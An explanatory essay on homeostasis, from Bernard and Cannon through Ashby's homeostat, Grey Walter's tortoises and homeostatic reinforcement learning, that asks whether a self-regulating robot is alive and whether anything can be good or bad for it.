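# Would a robot that maintains homeostasis be alive, and does biological value require life?

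## What is homeostasis, and what questions does a self-regulating robot raise?

Homeostasis is the process by which a system keeps its internal variables within limits, by detecting and correcting departures from them. The human body regulates variables such as temperature, blood sugar and water content in this way. Some robots do the same. A robot may monitor its battery charge and interrupt its work to find a charger, or monitor the temperature of its motors and slow down when they run too hot. A robot is homeostatic when regulating such variables governs what it does.

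Physiologists developed the idea of homeostasis to explain how organisms stay alive, and some of them treat it as the defining feature of life. A self-regulating robot resembles an organism in this respect, so we can ask whether it is alive. We can also ask whether things can be good or bad for a machine in the way that food is good for a dog and poison is bad for it, and whether the machine would have to be alive for that to be possible.

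### Bernard's internal environment and Cannon's word

The idea goes back to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who argued in the 1850s that the tissues of a higher animal sit in fluid, chiefly blood and lymph, and have little direct contact with the outside world. He called this fluid the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. In his last work, in 1878, he wrote that the constancy of this environment is the condition of a free and independent life. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that the constancy comes first and that the animal's freedom to move about in changing weather depends on it.

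"Fixity" overstates what Bernard had in mind. Bechtel and Bich (2024) note in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that he wrote of "relative constancy" for water and described oxygen as "more or less constant". He also thought an organism could be alive without a steady interior. He distinguished latent life, as in seeds; oscillating life, in which internal conditions vary with the surroundings, as in plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates; and constant or free life, which he attributed only to birds and mammals. Biologists extended the concept to invertebrates, plants and microbes only later, according to the history in *Kinorhesis*, and they still dispute its exact meaning.

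The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926. He used the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he meant a condition that varies within bounds. Bechtel and Bich reproduce his figures, which show how wide the bounds can be. Human body temperature normally moves between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day. A person whose temperature falls to 24 °C can't be active but can survive, while a temperature that stays at 42 to 43 °C is dangerous because certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate. Blood glucose commonly ranges from 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre, and serious symptoms appear only near 45. Cannon called the range between 45 and 70 the margin of safety.

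### One feedback loop, step by step

Negative feedback is the best understood way to keep a variable within limits. Billman divides the loop into four parts, which can all be found in a heated room. The variable is the air temperature. The sensor is a thermometer, which measures that temperature. The comparator is a thermostat, which compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen, say 20 °C. The effector is a furnace, which heats the air. When the room cools to 18 °C, the thermostat switches the furnace on. The thermometer's reading rises as the air warms, and at 20 °C the thermostat switches the furnace off. The feedback is "negative" because the response opposes the change that triggered it.

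A thermostat can keep a room's temperature stable only if a rise in temperature leads to *less* heating. If the thermostat is wired backwards, a warm room triggers more heating, which warms the room further, and the temperature keeps rising. This is why Billman requires any negative feedback loop to have an odd number of inverse links, in which more of one thing leads to less of the next. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby made the broader point that stability belongs to the whole arrangement rather than to any single part. An engineer may know how five of a thermostat's six links behave and still be unable to tell whether the device will be stable.

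The physiologist Harold Hammel wrote the same loop as an equation for body temperature, which Bechtel and Bich give as

R − R₀ = α (T − T_set)

Here R is the body's regulated metabolic level, R₀ its basal level, T the measured temperature, T_set the target temperature, and α the strength of the response. α has to be negative for heat production. If the target is 37 °C and the measured temperature is 36.5 °C, the bracket (T − T_set) is −0.5, so R rises above R₀ and the body makes extra heat, for instance by shivering. As the heat raises T, the bracket shrinks towards zero and R falls back towards R₀.

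Researchers disagree about whether anything in the body corresponds to T_set. In a thermostat, the target is held in a physical part that can be turned by hand. Hammel placed its counterpart in a region of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, but the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky, whose argument Bechtel and Bich recount, denies that this region compares anything with a setpoint. He describes several independent loops that together produce a balance point. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, recalls that he used to think the subject very easy to teach because he taught it as a thermostat. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* treats the body's comparators as metaphorical constructs.

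The dispute matters for robots because a robot's target is usually an explicit number in its software, while a body may hold no such number anywhere. If homeostasis meant steering towards a stored setpoint, a robot might qualify more easily than a mammal. Cannon's emphasis on limits avoids this odd result. It also allows for anticipation. Billman imagines a furnace that starts as soon as a window opens, before the air has cooled. Similarly, an athlete's heart rate rises before the starting pistol fires.

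### Essential variables and mere reactivity

An essential variable is an internal quantity that must stay within limits if the system is to persist. Ashby observes that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a drop in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will quickly be fatal. Ashby thought an experimenter could find the essential variables without any prior theory of life, by disturbing one variable after another and watching what happens. The animal recovers from some disturbances, but after others the deviations grow until it has turned into something very different, such as a dead body. Survival then means that no essential variable goes outside its limits.

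A system's viability range is the set of values within which it persists. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) describes a "viability zone" defined by the lower and upper bounds of the essential variables.

In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) put a puzzle about Ashby's theory to his students. In the theory, which Ashby also embodied in a machine called the homeostat, a system reorganises itself when its essential variables go out of bounds. But if a variable is essential, how can it go out of bounds without death? And if death does not follow, in what sense is it essential? Part of the answer may be that a variable has two sets of limits, as in Cannon's numbers. Crossing the inner limit triggers a correction, because a regulator that responded only at the outer limit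 would act too late. Glucose at 60, for example, has left its common range and triggered a correction, but it is still well inside the range in which a person survives.

Reactivity, the capacity to change state or behaviour in response to internal or external conditions, is a much weaker property than homeostasis. Every homeostatic system is reactive, but many reactive systems, such as thermometers and automatic doors, regulate nothing. A system can even return to a former state after a disturbance without a regulator. When a pendulum is pushed to one side, a force pulls it back. Ashby remarks that a mediaeval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the centre, but it has no sensor or effector and draws on no energy supply to correct itself.

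### Why a steady state is not equilibrium

The pendulum is a poor model of a living body because it ends up hanging still. In the Nautilus interview *Antonio Damasio Tells Us Why Pain Is Necessary* (2018), the neuroscientist complains that people hear "homeostasis" and think of equilibrium. In thermodynamics, equilibrium is the state in which differences have evened out and nothing drives further change, so an organism that reached it would be dead.

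A dead rat in a room at 20 °C soon reaches 20 °C and stays there. A live rat stays much warmer than the room, so it constantly loses heat and has to burn food to replace it. Its temperature holds steady because energy keeps flowing through it. Bechtel and Bich explain that Cannon avoided the word "equilibrium" because it already had an exact meaning for simple closed systems in which known forces balance, and an organism is an open system. In the Nautilus interview, Damasio adds that organisms store more energy than they presently need. Someone with almost no energy reserves left who catches flu can easily die, which is one reason bodies store fat.

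None of this separates organisms from machines. A charged battery is also out of equilibrium, as is a heated room with the winter air outside. A robot that recharges itself spends energy to stay out of equilibrium, much as the rat does.

### Regulating a bath and regulating a body

One of Ashby's examples is a thermostat that keeps a bath of water at 37 °C. If something heats the water to 40 °C, the thermostat brings it back to 37 °C, and in one apparatus the temperature might always stay between 36 and 40 °C. A healthy human body also stays near 37 °C, and someone looking at a chart of the two temperatures might not be able to tell which was which.

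A thermostat and a body differ in what happens when regulation fails. If the bath falls to 15 °C, the water is cold, but the thermostat is unharmed and will work as before once someone restores the gas. If the body overheats to 43 °C for long, proteins coagulate in the nerve cells, including those that do the regulating. The body's regulation therefore helps preserve its own regulator. A thermostat also lasts only under certain conditions, and Ashby mentions one of them, the melting point of its solder, but the device has no loop that protects the solder. Its only loop regulates the bath, for the benefit of whoever wanted warm water.

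The contrast holds wherever we draw the line between inside and outside, because it rests on whether the system's own persistence depends on the variable. That line is a matter of choice. Ashby noted that a mechanic's artificial arm may count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Likewise, if we draw the line around the thermostat and bath together, the water temperature becomes an internal variable, but the enlarged system also survives at 15 °C.

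The homeostatic robot is hard to classify by that test. Keeping its battery charged does more than serve a customer, because when the charge runs out, all the robot's activity stops, including its regulation. But its body remains intact, and someone can plug it in a week later. Much of the later argument depends on whether a robot with a flat battery is more like a dead animal or a thermostat with the gas off.

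### Three questions in one

Calling a robot hungry when it rolls towards its charger assumes answers to three questions: whether the robot is alive, whether the low charge is bad *for the robot* and not just for the person whose floor it was cleaning, and whether the robot feels anything.

Whether a robot is alive, whether it can do well or badly, and whether it feels anything are separate questions. People conflate them because the answer to each is yes for a dog. In the Nautilus interview, Damasio says that for most of the history of life, organisms regulated themselves automatically. They could fight and cooperate with no evidence that they knew they were doing so, and he calls them "living automata". If he is right, a creature can be alive, and can do well or badly, while feeling nothing. Whether something can do well or badly without being alive is more contentious. Observing a robot's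 behaviour can't settle this, because the disagreement is over what "good for" requires. An argument that answers one of the three questions needs a further premise to answer another.

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it. Ashby argues that stability of the essential variables is necessary for survival in any environment that is not wholly inactive. However, a mechanism that stabilises them does not guarantee survival, because the cold may be too extreme or a famine too severe. A condition is sufficient for something if it guarantees it. A fall in blood pressure to 30 is sufficient for death but not necessary, because animals die in many other ways.

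Self-regulation shows that the robot is alive only if homeostasis is sufficient for life. Physiology mostly offers evidence that homeostasis is necessary for life, and Bernard's seeds and lizards cast doubt even on that if homeostasis means a constant interior. Billman quotes a stronger view, that "homeostasis is life". But *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution* points out that people also apply the word to cruise control, and anyone who accepts both that view and that usage has to call a car's cruise control alive. Restricting the word to organisms avoids that conclusion, but it decides the robot's case by definition. The wider usage is preferable because it leaves open whether the robot is alive.

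Biological value is what is good or bad for a system's own survival. In Damasio's account, it originates in the homeostatic state of living tissue. It is different from moral value. Physiologists interpret fever as a way of making the body less hospitable to pathogens, so the same rise in temperature can be good for the patient and bad for the bacteria. A doctor can accept both judgements without thinking she has a moral duty to the bacteria. Nutritionists use the same term for a measure of protein quality, the percentage of the nitrogen absorbed from a food that the body retains.

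## How do robots regulate their own internal states?

People have built machines that regulate their own internal states since the late 1940s. Ashby and the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter made theirs out of magnets, valves and motors. Most later examples are computer simulations, and Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's soft robots of 2019 are only a proposal. None of these machines digests food or rebuilds its own body.

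A robot can look lifelike without regulating anything its continued existence depends on. So for each robot we need to know which variable it regulates, what happens when regulation fails, and how much the designer decided in advance.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby wanted to explain how a system that follows fixed physical rules can come to behave adaptively. His usual example was a kitten that behaves chaotically near a fire at first and effectively later. To test his answer, he built a machine called the homeostat, which stood in a mental hospital outside Gloucester. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared it to four storage batteries in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each.

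Each unit regulates the angle of its magnet from a central position. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water between two electrodes, and the wire's position determines the current that the unit sends to the other three. In each of those units, the current passes through a coil and pushes the magnet round. Moving one magnet therefore pushes the other three, and their movements in turn push it.

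Every connection has a direction and a strength. With some combinations of these settings, the magnets settle at the centre and return there if one is pushed aside. With others, a small displacement produces a push in the same direction, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster. The same kind of feedback occurs in the room with the thermostat wired backwards.

For a single unit that feeds back only into itself, we can simplify the behaviour to one line:

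rate of change of x = a · x

Here x is the magnet's angle and a is the setting of the connection. If a is −0.5 per second, a magnet 10° to the right of centre at first moves back at 5° per second, then slows as it nears the centre. If a is +0.5 per second, the magnet at first moves away at 5° per second, then speeds up.

In an ordinary regulator the parameter a is fixed, but the homeostat can change it. When a magnet swings out to about 45°, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to a new setting. The switch keeps stepping until a setting brings the magnet back. The relay then opens and the switch stops, so the machine keeps the last setting it reached.

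Ashby filled the switches with values from a published table of random numbers. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The machine doesn't calculate in advance which combinations will work. It rejects each one that lets a magnet swing out of range and stops at the first that doesn't. Ashby called a system that selects its own settings in this way *ultrastable*.

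He tested a single unit by reversing its connection by hand. The magnet moved away from the centre, the switch changed setting once, and the magnet returned. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three settings that failed before the fourth worked. He also tried complications he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. In one test he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. The machine became unstable and stepped through its settings until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings kept the magnets stable only while they were joined.

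An automatic pilot that uses ordinary feedback will make every roll worse, and never stop doing so, if it is connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. Ashby pointed out that a homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the deviation reached the limit, and would then start trying other settings. It would still have to find a good one before the plane hit the ground. If only one setting in a thousand worked, a random search would need about a thousand tries on average, all of them on the real aeroplane.

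Ashby thought that organisms adapt by the same principle. He cited the biologist Herbert Jennings's account of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, in a cloud of carmine particles. The animal tries one response after another until something works. It first bends aside, then briefly reverses the current of water that carries the particles in, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away.

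The homeostat searches in a similar way to *Stentor*, but it has nothing comparable at risk. When regulation fails, a magnet tilts too far and a switch moves to another setting, but the machine is undamaged however long the magnet stays tilted. The magnets' angles represent essential variables, but the homeostat doesn't need to keep them within limits to stay intact. Ashby also chose the 45° limit, the wiring and the available settings, and left open only which setting the machine would end up with.

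### Grey Walter's tortoises

Walter's robots were designed to regulate the charge in their batteries, which their activity depended on. The Grey Walter Online Archive dates the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949. Walter worked at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol and used the tortoises, as he called them, to test whether a brain's abilities might come more from the richness of its connections than from the number of its cells. Each tortoise had the electronic equivalent of two cells.

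In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland (2003) uses Walter's unpublished notes to reconstruct how Walter's robot tortoises worked. A tortoise had three wheels, and the front one both drove and steered. A photoelectric cell always faced the way the front wheel pointed. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the wheel while the driving motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise looped across the floor. When the cell caught a moderate light, the steering stopped and the driving motor went to full speed, which sent the tortoise roughly towards the light. A very bright light started the steering motor again at half speed, and the tortoise veered away. If its shell bumped into something, the circuit began to oscillate, and the tortoise butted and turned until it was clear. Light had no effect on it while this was happening.

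Recharging relied on this circuit amplifying the photocell's signal less as the battery ran down. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery turned away because the lamp was bright enough to trigger avoidance. When the battery was low, the lamp had only the effect of a moderate light, and the tortoise would drive straight in. The charger would then hold it still until the battery was full, when the lamp would repel it again and it would leave.

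The tortoise's falling charge itself changes how it responds to light, and the changed response would restore the charge. The tortoise has no battery gauge and no stored target, so if homeostasis required a comparator with a setpoint, it would not qualify even if it recharged itself perfectly.

Walter's robots probably never completed the full recharging cycle, since Holland found no record that it ever succeeded. Walter admitted that most of his creatures, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside" with their energy exhausted. A BBC newsreel of about 1950 claimed that Elsie ran home to her kennel when her batteries began to fail, but Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled her steering to produce the straight run in the film. The lamp eventually set fire to the original hutch, and the replacement had a lamp but no new charger.

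*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a circuit-by-circuit account on a website about the history of robots, reports that neither a restored tortoise from 1951 nor the later replicas have started approaching a bright lamp when their batteries ran low. The effect may only need fine adjustment of the relays and the right level of light in the room. The account also quotes a 1951 article by K. H. Fletcher, who argued that the tortoise failed to turn away from the lamp because a weak battery could not drive the steering motor. Photographs show the tortoise Elsie following the light into the hutch, but they don't show that a low battery was the reason.

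Walter read a lot into the behaviour of his robot tortoises. When a tortoise facing a mirror detected the reflection of its headlamp, it switched the lamp off. The reflection then disappeared, so the lamp came back on. Walter said that a biologist who saw the resulting dance in an animal would take it for self-recognition. The photograph that Holland examined shows a more regular movement than the dance Walter drew, and the brightest light in it comes from a candle on the tortoise's back, which the circuit did not control. Such cases are a reason to examine a robot's circuit before describing its behaviour in terms used for animals.

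When a tortoise's regulation failed, its battery went flat and it stopped until someone charged it. Walter fixed all of its responses in advance, and it could not change them without an extra learning circuit. If someone had crossed its wires, it would have kept making the same mistake. The homeostat could revise its own settings but, unlike the tortoise, which depended on its battery, it did not depend on the variables it regulated.

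### Di Paolo's robot with inverted vision

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo applied Ashby's principle to a simulated mobile robot. The robot had to approach one light after another. A small neural network controlled it. Each neuron in the network was a simple unit whose activity depended on the sensors and on the other neurons connected to it.

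Each neuron had bounds on its activity. When its activity went outside them, the connections around it could then change. A neuron out of bounds corresponds to the homeostat's magnet at 45°, and the connection changes to its stepping switch.

Di Paolo produced the controllers by artificial evolution, in which a computer scores many candidate controllers, keeps the best and makes variants of them. He selected robots that could approach lights over a long period while their neurons stayed within bounds. Then he swapped left and right in their vision. A light on a robot's left now registered on its right, so the responses that used to bring the robot closer steered it the wrong way.

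At first the robots lost the ability to reach the lights. In most cases this pushed neurons out of bounds and changed their connections. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and approached lights again. They also eventually adapted when Di Paolo radically altered the strength of their sensors and motors.

Evolution is probably why bringing the neurons back within bounds also restores the robot's ability to find a light. A neuron's bounds concern only its own activity, not light, but Di Paolo selected controllers whose neurons stayed within bounds while the robot was succeeding, so in many of them failure would push the neurons out of bounds. However, if a robot's neurons happen to stay within bounds as it moves away from the light, nothing prompts its connections to change. Di Paolo called his results preliminary and said that the model left a series of questions unsolved.

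This robot can move and revise its own responses. However, the variable it regulates is neural activity, and a robot that never recovers still exists but reaches no lights. Di Paolo did not program the recovery itself, but he chose the task, the basis for selection, and the rule that a neuron's connections become changeable when its activity goes out of bounds.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

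The homeostat searches blindly, and it starts searching only after a variable has left its limits. A program that uses reinforcement learning can learn from smaller changes. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to the most reward in the long run. The programmer usually decides what earns reward, such as points in a game.

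Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from the state of the body instead. Theirs is a computational model of how animals behave, and they tested it in simulation. The model starts with *drive*, which is the distance between the internal state and its set point. With two internal variables and ordinary Euclidean distance, drive is

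D = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²]

where h₁ and h₂ are the current levels, say of energy and water, and h₁* and h₂* are their set points. The reward for an action is the reduction in drive that it brings about:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. If it eats enough to remove the energy deficit, the water deficit remains and its drive falls to 4, so the reward for the meal is 1. If the agent had no water deficit to begin with, the same meal would reduce its drive from 3 to 0, and the reward would be 3.

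Keramati and Gutkin use a more general distance, with adjustable exponents in place of the square and the square root. If drive is the square of the Euclidean distance, the meal lowers it from 25 to 16 in the thirsty agent and from 9 to 0 in the agent that isn't thirsty. The reward is 9 both times, so thirst no longer affects the reward for eating. Squaring also makes the reward for food increase with hunger. For an agent whose only deficit is energy, one unit of food earns 36 − 25 = 11 at a deficit of 6 and 4 − 1 = 3 at a deficit of 2, whereas under plain Euclidean distance it earns 1 in both cases. If the distance is instead raised to the power 1.5, thirst reduces the reward for the meal from about 5.2 to 3.2, and a unit of food still earns more at a deficit of 6 than at a deficit of 2.

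An agent can't come out ahead by starving itself and then eating, because moving away from the set point has a negative reward and reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. An agent that starts at its set point and lets a deficit of 3 develop receives −3. When it eats on the next step, it receives a reward of 3, discounted to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which leaves it 0.3 worse off than if it had stayed at the set point.

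The general result takes a line of algebra. Write γ for the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the example, and Dₜ for the drive at step t. Then

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can maximize the total only by keeping its future drives as small as possible, with more weight on the near future. Seeking reward is therefore the same task as staying close to the set point.

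A surplus also counts as distance from the setpoint. If an agent with a deficit of 3 eats 5 units, it ends with a surplus of 2, so its drive falls only from 3 to 2 and the meal earns a reward of 1. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that this gives the agent a reason to work off any surplus. It contrasts this with a version that counts only deficits, where a sated agent has no reason to make itself hungry again. The deficit-only version is a better model of fat reserves.

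These formulas contain no equivalent of death. If a deficit grows from 3 to 300, the calculation continues unless the programmer has added a rule that ends the run at some limit. The programmer also chooses the variables, their set points and how distance from them is measured. The mathematics would work equally well if h₁ were the agent's distance from a red square on the floor. So the formula alone does not make a variable essential, and whether the reward is good for the agent in any sense is a separate question.

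### Man and Damasio's vulnerable machines

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) want machines for which regulation would have real consequences. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. They answer that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself, as organisms do.

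They proposed to build such agents from soft materials. The research they drew on included electronic skin that detects and locates damage, and soft circuits that heal after a cut. Soft materials are suitable because they can be damaged by degrees. A rigid arm may snap with little warning, while a skin full of sensors can register stretching, pressure and small tears, and a controller can respond before the damage gets worse. The robot's body would then supply the variables to regulate, so its programmer wouldn't need to invent them.

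Man and Damasio expected such machines to function better across a range of environments. They also suggested that, under certain conditions, machines with a process resembling homeostasis might acquire a source of motivation and a way of evaluating behaviour akin to feelings. They presented a design and a research programme, but no working robot.

Man and Damasio later tested part of the idea in software with Hartmut Neven. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they trained neural networks to classify images of handwritten digits and of clothing. In a standard network, the images have no effect on the machinery that classifies them. In the homeostatic version, classifying an image could excite or inhibit the network's own artificial neurons, which changed how fast they learned. Accurate classification therefore helped the network maintain its own ability to learn.

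They then changed which labels went with which images over time, so the networks had to unlearn old associations and learn new ones. The homeostatic networks adapted better than the standard ones, especially when the labels changed fastest. This result is interesting because one might expect vulnerability to handicap a learner. When old associations stopped working, the network's errors may have disturbed its internal state, which changed how fast it learned.

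The experiment supports the claim that machines with a homeostatic design can function better. It provides much less support for the claim about feeling, because a learning rate that responds to the network's mistakes is useful whether or not anything is at stake for the network. It is also unclear whether the network has much to lose, since the experimenter can restart it from a saved copy if its learning rate goes badly wrong.

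Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, call ordinary software "immortal" because people can copy it to other hardware and run it there. They argue for *mortal* computation, in which the program is inseparable from the particular hardware it runs on, so everything the system has learned is lost when that hardware fails. This too is a theoretical proposal, but it identifies one way in which the simulations are safer than any animal, since copies can preserve what they have learned. Walter's tortoises were no more mortal than the simulations in this sense, because they had learned nothing that a flat battery could erase.

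### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently combined homeostatic reward with deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns which actions to take. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies this method to simulated agents that live alongside a partner. Each agent earns reward by bringing its internal state closer to its set point. It also has a vulnerable body, so a poor internal state makes regulation harder, as it does in a real body but not in a thermostat. If low energy slows an agent down, for example, the agent takes longer to reach food and its energy falls further.

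The experiment tested when such agents would help each other. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own. Helping emerged only when the states were coupled. Agents earn reward by reducing their own drive, and an agent that merely observes its partner's hunger doesn't reduce its own drive by feeding it. With coupling, the partner's hunger adds to the agent's drive, so relieving it earns reward. The agents learned how to help, but the experimenters built in the coupling that made helping rewarding.

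Designs differ in how they handle several needs at once. Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines them into one distance. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative in which a separate sub-agent learns to meet each need, and the sub-agents compete over what the agent does next.

Some researchers apply the word "homeostatic" to variables that have little to do with a body. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) adds a regulating module to a standard learning algorithm. The module tracks internal signals such as "stress" and measures the agent's discomfort as half the squared distance from a set point. When stress rises too high, the module increases the learning rate, which should correct the faulty behaviour that caused it. These signals describe how well learning is going, so an agent could score perfectly on all of them while the battery of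 the computer it runs on was about to run out.

The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) stays closer to the body. It is a proposal for how to design artificial agents, and its variables include available energy, heat and strain on the actuators, the parts that move a robot. It keeps the ordinary reward for doing a task and subtracts a cost for leaving the preferred ranges:

total reward = task reward − λ · homeostatic cost

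The number λ determines how much weight the robot's internal state gets relative to its work. Suppose that carrying a heavy crate earns a reward of 10, and that the strain on the motors brings a penalty of 4, which is multiplied by λ. With λ = 1 the total is 6, so the robot does better carrying the crate than standing still, which earns 0. With λ = 3 the total is −2, so it does better leaving the crate. The designer sets λ, and if it is zero, the robot has no incentive to spare its motors except where damage would interfere with the work.

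## Do the definitions of life in use include such robots?

Scientists and philosophers have proposed more than a hundred definitions of life, which differ on whether self-regulating machines are alive. We can compare the main kinds by testing them on the same robot. It moves on wheels, drives to a charger when its battery runs low and slows down when its motors overheat. It also learns from damage, so after falling off a step a few times, it avoids the step. But it can't repair itself, grow or build another robot, and a factory made all its parts.

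### Lists of vital properties

Many definitions of life are lists of properties. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, gives the ones people normally mention: self-organisation, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism. The robot is responsive, and its learning is adaptation in the everyday sense. It doesn't grow, develop or reproduce, and whether it metabolises depends on how strictly we define metabolism.

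A bare list of properties doesn't settle how many of them a living thing needs. Boden argues that self-organisation is central and the others are aspects of it. She defines self-organisation as order that develops from the system's own character, without a designer imposing it. The robot's designers imposed nearly all of its order, so it doesn't qualify as self-organising. Self-organisation alone isn't enough for life, though. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, two liquids form whorls and circles when mixed, but nobody thinks the mixture is alive.

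Koh and Ling (2013), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, build on a list of conditions for life by the biochemist Daniel Koshland, who wanted to cover extraterrestrial life too. On Koshland's list, a living thing has a program and can change it, has a boundary, uses energy, regenerates to make up for wear and tear, adapts to hazards, and keeps its chemical processes from interfering with one another. Koh and Ling apply these conditions generously, treating a software procedure as equivalent to a separate chemical pathway, and conclude that some computer viruses are as alive as bacteria.

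By that standard the robot meets every condition except regeneration. The self-healing circuits that Man and Damasio discussed might satisfy that one too, since Koh and Ling require only that a system can regenerate "parts of itself". On a stricter reading, the robot fails the first condition, having a program, because Koshland's program describes a living thing's ingredients as well as how they interact. The robot's software controls what the robot does but contains no instructions for making parts such as wheels.

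In *The Principles of Life*, the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti divided his criteria for life into two groups. A thing must meet the *absolute* criteria to be alive. It must be a unit that can't be divided without losing its character, have a metabolism, be inherently stable, carry information that serves the whole system, and regulate its own processes. The *potential* criteria are growth and reproduction, the capacity for hereditary change and evolution, and mortality. A living world needs these, but an individual can lack them and still be alive.

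The robot does well on stability, information and regulation, and we can grant that it is a unit. It fails on metabolism, which for Gánti means taking in matter and chemically converting it into the system's own constituents. The robot takes in electric current, which doesn't become part of its body. Its inability to reproduce doesn't rule out its being alive, because Gánti treats reproduction as only a potential criterion. A sterile animal can therefore be alive, and a robot that met all five absolute criteria would be alive even if it never copied itself.

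Abbott and Persson, in *The problem of defining life* (2026), doubt that any checklist can define life. They prefer "family resemblance", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that members of a category may have many overlapping similarities without all sharing any one property. For example, solitaire is a game because it resembles other card games, even though most games need several players. Abbott and Persson collected about 30 criteria for life from textbooks and papers, and scored 32 entities on each, from zebrafish and bacteria to snowflakes and viruses. Living things mostly clustered together. Red blood cells and sperm, which met 14 or 15 criteria, grouped with the living things, while viruses, which met 12 or 13, grouped with the non-living ones.

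They included no machines, but we can score the robot ourselves. If we are generous, it has a boundary, order, homeostasis, regulatory mechanisms, movement, responses to stimuli and purposiveness. We might add that it feeds, adapts, can die, and reproduces with the help of a factory. It would then meet eleven criteria, slightly fewer than a virus does. However, eight of the criteria are for materials or parts found in organisms on Earth, such as DNA, enzymes and cells, so a machine is bound to score badly however it behaves.

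### The evolutionary definition

NASA uses a working definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The word "chemical" may not exclude the robot, since Abbott and Persson point out that almost anything could count as a chemical system. It is harder to judge whether the robot is self-sustaining. It relies on a charger that someone else supplies, but animals also rely on food they didn't make. The robot does not meet the last condition because it has no offspring, and Darwinian evolution requires things that reproduce, with inherited differences that affect how many offspring they have.

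Di Paolo's simulated robots are a harder case because artificial evolution produced their controllers. The population of controllers did evolve in a sense, but it is doubtful that it was self-sustaining, since the computer did the copying and Di Paolo chose what counted as success. A robot running one of the finished controllers would be no more able to evolve than ours.

*What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) collects 68 definitions of life from researchers. One, by the biologist Arthur Lander, combines evolution with regulation, counting as life "those systems that arise when natural selection gives rise to automatic control". Lander uses "automatic control" as engineers do, to mean a mechanism that keeps working well despite unpredictable disturbances. Our robot has automatic control, but engineers gave it that control, so by this definition it isn't alive. Oddly, if natural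 selection somehow produced an exact duplicate of the robot, the definition would count only the duplicate as alive, though no test on the two machines could tell them apart.

Boden sets out several objections to requiring evolution for life. Individuals don't evolve, so the basic example of a living thing would be a population over many generations rather than a lion or an oak. A population that had stopped evolving would be dormant at best. Requiring instead that an individual belong to a self-reproducing species that has evolved casts doubt on mules, which are sterile hybrids of a horse and a donkey, and makes an animal's being alive depend on something outside the animal.

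She also imagines genetic engineers creating a radically new organism that copies itself perfectly, so it can't vary or evolve. It feeds, grows and heals, but it isn't alive under the definition. For the same reason, the definition would make it self-contradictory to say that God created each species separately. That claim is false, but biologists needed evidence, not just a definition, to refute it.

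Defenders of the evolutionary definition can reply that perfect copying may be physically impossible. Korzeniewski (2001), in *Cybernetic Formulation of the Definition of Life*, argues that the random thermal motion of molecules makes some errors inevitable. But this doesn't answer Boden's objection, which is about what the word "life" means, because we can understand the description of an unvarying organism whether or not one could exist.

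A defender can also apply the requirement to populations. In the collection by Bender and colleagues, Jamie Davies writes that populations of living things can reproduce, though not every individual can. Eörs Szathmáry separates living systems from units of evolution, and says that the two overlap greatly but are not the same. These replies allow a mule to count as alive, but they give up the claim that an individual must be able to evolve to be alive.

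Boden replies that evolution explains so much in biology that scientists may reasonably build it into the concept of life, even if this seems counter-intuitive at first. She provisionally keeps evolution on her list. Its explanatory importance is a good reason to study life through it, but evolution may explain how living things came to exist without being part of what makes each one alive. The science writer Philip Ball takes this view in his contribution to *What Lives?*, where he argues that natural selection is the only known way for the necessary complexity to arise spontaneously, but isn't an intrinsic property of living things.

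Mules are alive even though they are sterile, so the robot's inability to evolve is weak evidence that it isn't alive. But this doesn't show that the robot is alive, because a mule shares almost everything else with fertile animals, including cells that grow and divide, and the robot doesn't.

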